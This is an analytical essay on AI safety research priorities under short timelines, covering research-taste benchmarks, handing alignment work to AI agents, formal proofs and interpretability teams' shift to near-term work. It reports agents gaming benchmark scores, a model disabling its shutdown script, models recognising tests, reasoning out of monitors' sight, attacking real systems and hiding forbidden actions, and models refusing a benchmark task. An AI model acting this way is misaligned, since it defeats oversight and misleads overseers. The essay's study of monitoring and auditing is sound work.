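Human direction is less valuable if AI systems can choose good research themselves. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this ability, which they call experimental research taste. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second AI system wrote the code in every run, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each run had up to 40 hours on one advanced chip, with one experiment at a time.

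For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the human cost. Because experiments ran one after another, a multiplier of 2.3 means the model needed less than half the expert's experimental time. That saving matters most in serial research.

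The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled only every 14.6 months.

None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. About 72% of the human submissions combined published components, 20% followed known recipes and 8% modified a component. Forty hours of work on a practical problem may be a poor test of whether people or AI systems can invent something new.

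Two other limits matter more for a handoff. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, as is usual in real research. Without it, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. TasteVal also assigned every model a problem, so it did not test whether AI can choose one worth solving.

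Choosing good research questions seems to be harder for current systems than designing studies. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. People who can identify important safety problems therefore still have something useful to pass on to AI systems, though the models are improving quickly.

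The same improvement also brings the deadline closer. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, but it shows why capable AI researchers are useful only if they arrive some time before AI becomes too dangerous to rely on. One commenter on Nesov's post, Kabir Kumar, objected that the argument assumes AI able to do long-term alignment research will have little agency of its own. Another replied that current systems had little, which was reasonable in April 2025, but by September 2026 Claude was working largely on its own for 11 days at a time. Working independently for that long doesn't show that a system has harmful goals, but a system that did have them would have more opportunity to do damage.

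### Who would set the AI systems to work

In a reply to Nesov, Jurkovic pointed out that a large AI workforce will work on what its owners want. If a company's leaders don't respect a research agenda, their AI systems probably won't continue it, and the human work will have been wasted. Jurkovic therefore advised researchers to build credibility and agree on a clear account of how their work would reduce risk. There may also be a period when AI agents can carry out research but not manage it, and companies hire experts to supervise them. People without visible credentials or good relations with a company would be less likely to get those jobs.

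John Wentworth thought Jurkovic had misjudged who would decide what the AI systems worked on. He argued that no company had a large lead and that none kept its best models private for long. As long as one leading company kept selling access, outside researchers could use its models to work on whatever they liked. He thought these researchers would do better to learn how to use AI researchers well than to try to win over executives.

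Lucas Teixeira answered that outsiders would lack computing power, because companies with automated research would use more of their chips for that research and sell less computing power to the public. Wentworth doubted that alignment research would need that much. Thane Ruthenis gave other reasons why outsiders might lose access to the models. A company might stop selling a model that was too useful for cyberattacks, or that could run profitable businesses for the company itself. It might also sell only to large, vetted customers. And if progress sped up, outsiders who were 90 days behind could be using something like GPT-2 while the company had GPT-4.

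For most of 2026, events supported Wentworth's position. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) announced two versions of one model in September. Fable was available to the public, while Mythos, which had safeguards suited to cybersecurity and the life sciences, went only to trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept this arrangement in November and lowered the price. The restrictions concern abilities that an alignment theorist rarely needs, although both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks.

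On 30 November, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. This is close to what Ruthenis expected. Outsiders can still use the models already on sale, but a long pause would leave them behind people using newer models inside Anthropic.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than Teixeira feared, at least for modest projects. The April experiment cost $22 per agent-hour, which a small charity could afford for some weeks. At the same rate, 1,000 agents working for 30 hours would cost about $660,000. A researcher with a grant could start a handoff without any company's approval, but only a company or a large funder could run one at the scale Jurkovic had in mind. Jurkovic's advice about credibility still applies to a handoff that large,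 and funders would need persuading as well as companies.

### What the machine-checked proofs of 2026 show

The best evidence that AI can speed up long chains of theoretical work comes from mathematics. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude translated the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

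A human project with a similar aim had begun in 2024 under the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. According to Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, Buzzard had a five-year grant of about £934,000 and planned only to reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s. Claude achieved more in 11 days, about 1/166 of the time. In November, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described how 1,000 agents reproduced the result, compared with dozens in the September run. Anthropic's announcement of the new model gives a time of 30 hours. If this was the same run, a team at least ten times larger, with a newer model, finished about nine times sooner. That would fit with some of the work having to happen in sequence, though the minimum time was clearly well under the 11 days of the first attempt.

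The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, was a longer job. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which completed a Lean version in 24 days. This version has 43.1 million lines. In November the company published a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, begun in 2005. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, researchers and AI agents can use the Lean version's definitions and theorems directly in new proofs.

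These results are strong evidence against the idea that thousands of dependent steps must take years. They also show AI systems making good use of cumulative human work. But in each case, humans had finished the mathematics first. The agents working on finite simple groups even started from a detailed plan of the proof, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Nesov's argument, by contrast, concerns research agendas where nobody knows what the finished theory would look like.

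AI has also solved open problems, so it doesn't always need a finished human proof. But in those cases it had an exact question to work on, and in alignment, as Africa argued, people still have to supply one. Researchers may agree that an AI system should "allow correction", for example, and still disagree about which mathematical property would express this. A handoff therefore becomes much more promising once somebody turns a vague worry into a question with a checkable answer.

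Soares's toy model shows how much depends on the share of work that reaches this point. If proofs take up 60% of one of its 25-year chunks of serial research, and AI does them 166 times faster, the 15 years spent on them shrink to about a month, but the other ten years remain. For the whole chunk to fit into six months with the rest still at human speed, about 99% of it would have to be checkable work.

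This is probably too pessimistic, because fast proofs should speed up conceptual work as well. A theorist who learns overnight what follows from a definition can discard a bad one the next morning instead of building on it for years. The group-theory project suggests how this might work. The agents' work translating the published proof exposed 34 noteworthy problems in it. The most serious was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the team had to find another route. AI systems that quickly find where an argument fails could shorten the generational cycle that Soares described, although finding a gap in a proof is easier than noticing that a correct proof concerns the wrong thing.

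Even in mathematics, a proof that passes a computer check isn't necessarily useful. The proof assistant Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but people still have to judge whether the definitions are the right ones. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are sympathetic to a large formalisation effort but warn that a rushed one would more likely do lasting damage than simply waste resources.

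### What could check alignment theory

Lean can verify some of the work in alignment theory. If a researcher claims that an ideal agent with certain goals will always accept correction, AI systems can try to prove this and Lean can check the proof. But Lean can't confirm that a real neural network resembles the ideal agent. Researchers have to test that with experiments, where benchmark scores usually take the place of a proof checker.

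AI systems are good at finding ways to raise a score without solving the underlying problem. In April, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics question was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. In another task, models had to judge whether code was correct, and an agent ran the code instead. Agents also worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and they found new ones after trying to block them. In August, Opus 4.8 monitored about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts to cheat in 39. Anthropic thinks it probably caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but future models may not.

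Where no score exists, people have to judge the work. TASTE reached an estimated 77% agreement only after its researchers discussed their disagreements and kept only strongly held opinions. METR (2026) included a set of rated conceptual arguments in its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, and that test also depends on how well the arguments were rated.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), explains why leaving unfinished research to AI systems could fail badly even if none of them tries to sabotage it. The paper separates crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. People still judge well on some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but on others their judgement is systematically wrong. Deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much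 stronger one may be one of the tasks people systematically get wrong.

Training an AI system to please human judges on such tasks leaves the mistakes that humans are least likely to notice. The system may also make errors that reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which lets the model under test see what the test is for. Other sciences have recovered from poor judgement because later experiments exposed it. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that a substance carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. With a dangerous AI system, researchers might discover their mistake only when the system is released.

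Many reassuring results can add to the problem if they share an assumption. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its next model is secretly working against it, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, and would have looked reassuring whether or not the model was working against the company. The probability then falls only to about 9%. A thousand copies of one AI system could share such an assumption, so their results may provide much less evidence than those of a thousand independent researchers.

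Checking may still be possible, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. But those methods used familiar ideas, and the team expects methods that are harder to understand if companies reward only results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest breaking hard judgements into easier parts, or training AI systems on questions with known answers and learning when the skill carries over to other questions. Both are unsolved research problems, so a researcher who relies on handing work to AI systems also relies on others to solve those problems.

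### How much value survives

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's estimate that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful is a rough guess, but a plausible one. If a researcher gives each of Nesov's first four conditions a 60% chance and treats them as independent, all four hold about 13% of the time. The conditions are probably linked, which would raise that figure, because work that people can check is also easier to defend to a company or a funder.

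With a 15-month median and constant risk, and without a handoff, a five-year theory project has to be about nine times as good as a one-year project. If a handoff preserves a tenth of the theory project's value when AI arrives first, and the one-year project keeps none, the theory project has to be only 3.7 times as good. Nesov's argument thus makes theory a reasonable choice for someone with an unusual talent for it, but doesn't make it the best choice for most people.

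Segerie worries that AI systems might inherit a flawed theory, and this risk can change the calculation a good deal. Suppose a theory has a 30% chance of being wrong. Its expected value falls by 30% if a wrong theory is merely useless, but by 60% if a wrong theory does as much harm as a right one does good. Nesov would presumably reply that AI systems with no human agenda might also go wrong, and that people would have less idea how.

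Segerie's case for spending the hours on empirical work instead has weakened since the exchange. In the 2026 experiments, AI systems did well-specified empirical work cheaply, and Wen and colleagues want to automate such work so that people can spend more time on vague and risky problems that need human judgement. An extra human hour spent tuning a method against a benchmark is worth less when an agent can do the same for $22. This strengthens the case for conceptual work over routine experiments, but not over governance work, which nobody can yet hand to an AI system in the same way.

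Segerie suspected motivated reasoning too, since theorists would like an argument that lets them carry on as before. That suspicion is less plausible for theorists who change how they work because of the argument.

### Writing for an AI successor

A researcher who accepts the argument should spend less time extending a theory and more time preparing it for someone else to finish. That means stating each open problem so that a reader with no other context can understand it, explaining why an answer would reduce risk, and listing the cases any acceptable answer must handle. The most valuable addition is a way to tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one. One commenter on Nesov's post put a framework for verifying an approach first among the things to prepare, along with evidence about whether the approach can work. Segerie, though sceptical, agreed that less but better guidance about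 methods and verification might be the most useful thing to leave.

Detailed instructions about what to try next are less useful, judging by the April results. Several different starting points, each a paragraph long, would probably help more than one long plan. They should include rival approaches and say how confident the writer is in each, so that the agents don't all follow the same mistaken idea. The record should also include failed attempts. Wen and colleagues note that scientists usually publish only their successes, which leaves the next researcher, human or AI, to repeat the failures.

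Some work should wait for better AI, and Jurkovic advised postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes it easier, although building a working system can also give a theory the credibility it needs. Researchers should start collecting data about slow processes now. A commenter made this point about research on ageing, where AI may one day analyse the results but cannot go back and collect 20 years of measurements. In AI safety, the equivalent might be a record of how successive models behave on the same tests, since companies may withdraw the older ones.

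Researchers can test a handoff now, before their plans depend on it. Bowkis and colleagues propose taking the notes, meeting records and code from a finished project, removing the later part, and comparing how well AI agents and people continue it. The project would have to be more recent than the models' training data, so that they couldn't recall the answer. An agent-foundations group could do this with one of its own results every time a new model came out. If the agents made no progress from the notes, the group could rewrite them and try again while the people who understood the problem were still there to explain it.

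## How interpretability teams moved from long-term to near-term work

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, is a good test of these arguments. It began as a long cumulative programme, and two of its leading teams have since moved towards work that produces results sooner. Google DeepMind's team explained its change of direction in December 2025, and Anthropic's team did so a year later. Their reasons show how far short timelines caused the change.

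### The plan to take networks apart

The long-term programme is called mechanistic interpretability. In a 2021 passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Elhage and colleagues compared it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it would explain known safety problems, uncover new ones and perhaps even predict the problems of models not yet built.

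Researchers began with models that recognise images. Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* recounts that they found single neurons that responded to wheels or to cars, and saw that the car neuron detected wheels underneath. Language models were harder to interpret because, although a few neurons had an obvious meaning, most responded to many unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many of them.

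Sparse autoencoders offered a way around this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent an activation, the list of numbers passing through one part of a model, as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct the original numbers from those features. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Researchers then began tracing how features combine into circuits. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which in turn helps to activate "Austin". By the time of the essay, researchers had traced only a few circuits by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

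People expected interpretability work to take years. Amodei was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also wanted more researchers in the field, and export controls that might give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability.

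An estimate of 5–10 years from April 2025 has the full programme finishing between 2030 and 2035. If superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any moment until it does, and its median date is 15 months away, the programme now has about a 16% chance of finishing before superintelligence if it takes until 2030, and a 1% chance if it takes until 2035. On Ord's forecast for transformative AI, the chances are roughly 85% and 60%. But Amodei thought partial progress would also help, since each advance makes it a little easier to find a model's problems. How well the programme suits a short timeline therefore depends on how useful its partial results are, and Google DeepMind's team found them less useful than it had hoped.

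### Google DeepMind's "pragmatic interpretability"

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that they hoped for a readable version of any activation. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a small number of features. New designs improved this score, but nobody could tell how much an improvement mattered, or how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful. In the first six months after the Anthropic paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team learned little about whether the method would do what they wanted.

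The team had predicted that a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from a model's activations, would handle unfamiliar data better if it used sparse features, but in practical tests it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model internally represents whether it has facts about a particular person. The team decided that the method was useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

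Other problems made complete reverse-engineering look unlikely. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed, and the remaining error showed no sign of disappearing. Models had also begun to reason at length and use tools, so researchers had much more to explain than a single prediction. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead.

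The team's main example of a better approach was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to make a "steering vector", a list of numbers representing awareness of being tested. Subtracting this vector from the model's activations raised the rate to about 8%, and sparse autoencoders did not work better. Nanda and colleagues say the vector might also have represented concepts related to misbehaviour, but they doubt that this explains the result.

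DeepMind's team now starts with a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. It then looks for a proxy task, a problem on a current model whose solution would be evidence of progress towards that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. The model always complied once they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown came first, so they didn't need to examine the network's internals.

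The team acknowledges that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score very well and still miss a model that deceives strategically. For open-ended exploration, the team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising, and advises extending that period at most once. If no good proxy exists yet, the team usually prefers to wait. For instance, it considers detecting deception extremely important in models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. But it is too unsure what such models will look like to study them productively, which is the nearsightedness that Ord described in 2014.

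### Anthropic's shift towards the next 18 months

Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work. The team now focuses mostly on research that it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The change had taken place over the preceding year. By May, Anthropic was already describing mapping mechanisms as the team's early work on its web page about the team, and saying that the team was increasingly applying its methods to real models.

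Lindsey begins with the needs of current safety work. Developers usually monitor a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning, which works less well if the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A day before Lindsey's update, the UK's AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer* (2026), which also warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

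AI systems have also misbehaved outside tests. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic needs to find out why this happens and explain it to the public. The answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" or which details of the situation influenced it, and interpretability tools are well suited to investigating both. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

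The old aim had also proved difficult, while translating activations into text was turning out to be feasible. Anthropic now uses such tools in monitors for deployed models. Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The team still does some long-term work, including basic research on how models think and generalise from their training, but it now studies models at several levels of detail and no longer concentrates on breaking them into their smallest parts. It also still works with its older tools. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a project from its fellows programme on a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

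### How much of this was about timelines

The two teams reached similar conclusions for somewhat different reasons.

| Possible cause | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | A supporting reason: AGI within 2–5 years is likely enough to deserve special attention | Implied by the 6–18 month horizon, but the leading reasons concern current models |
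| Present need | Current models provide realistic problems to study | The leading reason: monitoring and investigating misbehaviour |
| Slow progress on the old aim | A major reason, especially after the work on sparse autoencoders | A complete account of a model has proved difficult |
| New opportunities | Models show more behaviour worth studying, and simple methods often work | Tools can turn activations into readable text |

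Nanda and colleagues want their work to pay off within about ten years, but they would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. They think long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers move faster when they can test each one. They also believe AGI may arrive in two to five years, which adds urgency, but they consider either the value of quick feedback or the short timeline enough to support their general approach. They now think the best argument for the change is that the new work seems more useful.

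Soares and DeepMind's team would disagree even if they had the same timeline forecast. Soares thinks the most important alignment work may need decades of conceptual progress before anyone can tell whether it is right. DeepMind's team is sceptical of long bets without milestones, however far away AGI is. If the team is right, much of the supposed conflict between short timelines and cumulative research disappears, because the best way to do cumulative research already produces something testable every few months.

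Anthropic would have these needs on a long timeline too. Even if every forecaster moved their median AGI date to 2045, the company would still have to explain why its models had attacked real systems. But present needs and shorter forecasts are hard to separate completely as causes, because rapid progress produces both. A team that expected progress to stop next year would have less reason to build monitors for models that hide more of their reasoning.

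A short timeline doesn't necessarily lead teams to shift to near-term work. In 2025 Amodei feared that powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he saw this as a reason to speed up long-term interpretability research. The team's later shift to near-term work seems to have had more to do with what it had learned about how difficult that research was and how useful other tools were.

Both teams also work for companies that sell AI, so their employers benefit from tools they can use now. Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed direction to prove their worth to Google, and point out that researchers outside the companies had recommended much the same approach. Still, the two teams' choice is weak evidence about what a university group should do, since such a group cannot examine an unreleased model and has no monitors to run.

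### Where natural language autoencoders came from

If near-term work depends on a stock of earlier discoveries, a field that stops adding to the stock will eventually run short of useful tools. Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, are a good case to examine, because Anthropic was using them in safety audits by the time it published the method. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from May, explains how they turn activations into text. The method uses three copies of a language model:

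1. The target model, which the team leaves unchanged, processes some text and produces an activation.
2. The verbaliser takes the activation and writes an explanation of it in words.
3. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation.

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an activation in advance, so Anthropic scores the system on how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, and trains the verbaliser and the reconstructor together to improve that score. The explanations contain little information at first but become more informative during training.

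In Anthropic's tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, NLA explanations showed signs 16% of the time that the model suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations with users. NLAs also helped find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

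In a harder test, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, which caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor had to identify the motivation without seeing the training data. Without NLAs, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when it had other interpretability tools. With NLAs, it succeeded 12–15% of the time, so it still failed in most attempts.

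An NLA's explanation can also include details that were never in the text. These errors are easy to catch, but false statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to check, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and seeks confirmation from other methods. In May NLAs also took too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, because they generate hundreds of tokens (pieces of words) for every activation. By December Anthropic was running monitors based on text explanations of activations, so either they needed less compute by then or the monitors covered only some activations.

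NLAs build partly on the long-term research programme. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but it uses a passage of text instead of a few features. The team also took the auditing game from earlier interpretability research and compared the new tool with sparse autoencoders. The idea of getting models to explain themselves was not new either. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team's list of publications, includes an August 2024 note on reproducing a self-explanation method. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the same list, includes a December 2025 paper on Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about their own activations.

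But the method doesn't use the catalogue of 30 million features or the maps of circuits. It needs a language model good enough to describe an activation, and enough computing power to train two copies of that model. A team with no interest in complete reverse-engineering might have invented it, as long as it knew that activations contain concepts people can recognise. In this case, the most valuable things the long programme produced were a way of thinking about activations, tests for new tools, and people who knew how to build those tools.

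Another of Anthropic's tools shows how quickly such knowledge can accumulate. In 2026, the team introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Other researchers soon improved it on early layers with a version called the R-lens. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, had combined that improvement with one of their own. Their version sorts activations into groups, analyses each group separately and mostly ignores the groups that give poor results. All three versions appeared in the same year and each built on the previous one, so a lot of useful interpretability research is cumulative without being slow.

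These cases suggest that a field can keep producing new tools from earlier basic research for a while before the supply runs short. NLAs appeared 21 months after the note on self-explanation. If that interval is typical, stopping all basic research today would begin to reduce the supply of new tools in about September 2028. That would matter little if superintelligence arrived in early 2028, but on Ord's forecast most of the damage would come before AI transformed the world. The interval for one tool is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the case for keeping some basic research depends more on medium and long timelines than on short ones.

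### Too much ambition or too little

People disagree about whether the long programme was worth the effort. In May 2026, Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* of wishing that the typical AI safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems. Braun thought that jobs and funding rewarded safer choices, and thanked the people who had taken risks on ideas that had not worked, or not yet.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been pretty bad for the field overall, because the people doing it could have done something else. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse. He wished researchers had adopted the pragmatic attitude earlier, or had made much more careful claims about progress towards their ambitious goals. But he was glad people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's work,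 which is also ambitious and hard to finish quickly.

The loss he describes could be large. According to Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. If 200 of them had changed direction two years earlier, they would have had 400 more person-years for other work. However, some of the best pragmatic work was not possible then. Nanda and colleagues say that hardly anyone had observed models reacting to tests before 2025, although people had predicted it for years. Their own experience suggests a smaller loss. They think they progressed much more slowly than necessary in 2024 because they did not test sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, which they could have done that year.

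Braun's complaint fits interpretability less well than other kinds of research. Ambitious interpretability attracted hundreds of people, money from AI companies and much admiration. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research priorities wrote that the field had a "genius worship culture" and that the disappointing outcome was foreseeable. Nanda and colleagues also expect basic science to attract more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it.

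But the incentives may have changed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were already doing pragmatic interpretability, and Anthropic's team has since moved toward it. There is no comparable count for ambitious work, and Nanda and colleagues say they find it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded. Two of the most prominent teams now favour quick results, so a young researcher who wants to spend five years on basic questions has fewer obvious places to work. That makes Braun's worry more plausible now than it would have been in 2023.

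Another commenter on the DeepMind post made a broader version of Braun's argument, that asking how each project will reduce risk within ten years may drive people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, the commenter argued, could not have predicted what their theories would change. Someone replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They say that members of their own team disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do, and that some of the field should do it.

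Lindsey's team shows that there is a middle ground between a two-week limit and a decade without results. Its project on what makes a model behave like an assistant began with a vague question and a month or two of experiments without a clear goal. The team eventually found a pattern in the activations that may help make models more resistant to jailbreaks. Nanda and colleagues doubt that most researchers could copy this, because Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover.

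### Cammarata's case that full understanding is closer

Two months before Anthropic's announcement, Nick Cammarata, who had helped start the long-term programme, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that its goal was much closer than people thought. He re-examined the evidence that had convinced him and much of the field that neurons mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that both share.

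Cammarata thinks a neuron usually has one central job and extends it to related cases, which can look arbitrary to someone using weak tools. Older model designs made neurons harder to interpret. He found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, but 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret in a model with the same size and training data and a newer design. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), summarising the evidence from language models, reports that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, seemed to have one main job, and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

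If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years building tools to untangle something that was not tangled. This would be a good example of Soares's worry that a field will work with a slightly wrong concept until somebody re-examines its foundations. It would also be evidence against strict time limits, because Cammarata reached this conclusion only after many months of studying neurons.

Understanding a network through superposition seemed to require a new concept first, and nobody knew how long finding one would take. If researchers can read neurons directly, they can divide much of the work among thousands of AI agents, each describing a different set of neurons and testing its descriptions. Working in parallel might greatly shorten the 5–10 years in Amodei's estimate.

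So far the evidence supports only part of this. In November, Cammarata and his colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are sparse, meaning only a few matter at a time, and that short descriptions can predict what they do. The sparsity figures came from a single model, in which keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the specialised parts of its layers raised prediction error by 2.9%.

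inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more. Larger models are therefore tidier in proportion, but there is more to explain in each prediction.

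Knowing what individual neurons do is also not enough to explain why a model acted as it did. Suppose a decision depends on 20 neurons, and each has an independent 90% chance of having one main job. The chance that all 20 do is only about 12%. This exaggerates the difficulty if the secondary jobs rarely matter, but small gaps in the descriptions can add up. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* also reports sceptical reactions. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata himself calls it a working hypothesis.

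Nanda and colleagues proposed judging ambitious interpretability by the same practical tasks as other work, and Anthropic's auditing game would be a suitable one. Goodfire's methods could give an auditor descriptions of the neurons in a model that has a hidden motivation. If the auditor's success rate were then much higher than the 12–15% achieved with NLAs, even someone who expects AGI soon would have good reason to move more people back to ambitious interpretability.

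## Priorities in alignment, governance and capability monitoring at different horizons

Both interpretability teams changed their research without leaving interpretability. A shorter timeline can also change which area of AI safety should get additional work, because alignment, governance and capability monitoring take different lengths of time to produce results. Jurkovic's November list covers all three for someone who expects superintelligence in little more than a year. Ord's list of long-term actions in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* suits someone with ten years or more.

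Plans for a horizon of about five years have to come from other sources. For alignment, Google DeepMind published one in April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues. In governance, Illinois has passed a law that requires independent audits of AI companies from 2028. Also in governance, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement about international tools for deliberately slowing AI development. For monitoring, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that would let the public follow progress inside the leading companies.

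| Area | About one year | About five years | More than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Jurkovic: align and control the first automated researchers, keep written reasoning readable, get companies to spend more on safety | Google DeepMind: safety measures that fit current ways of building AI | Ord: foundational research, PhDs, new research fields |
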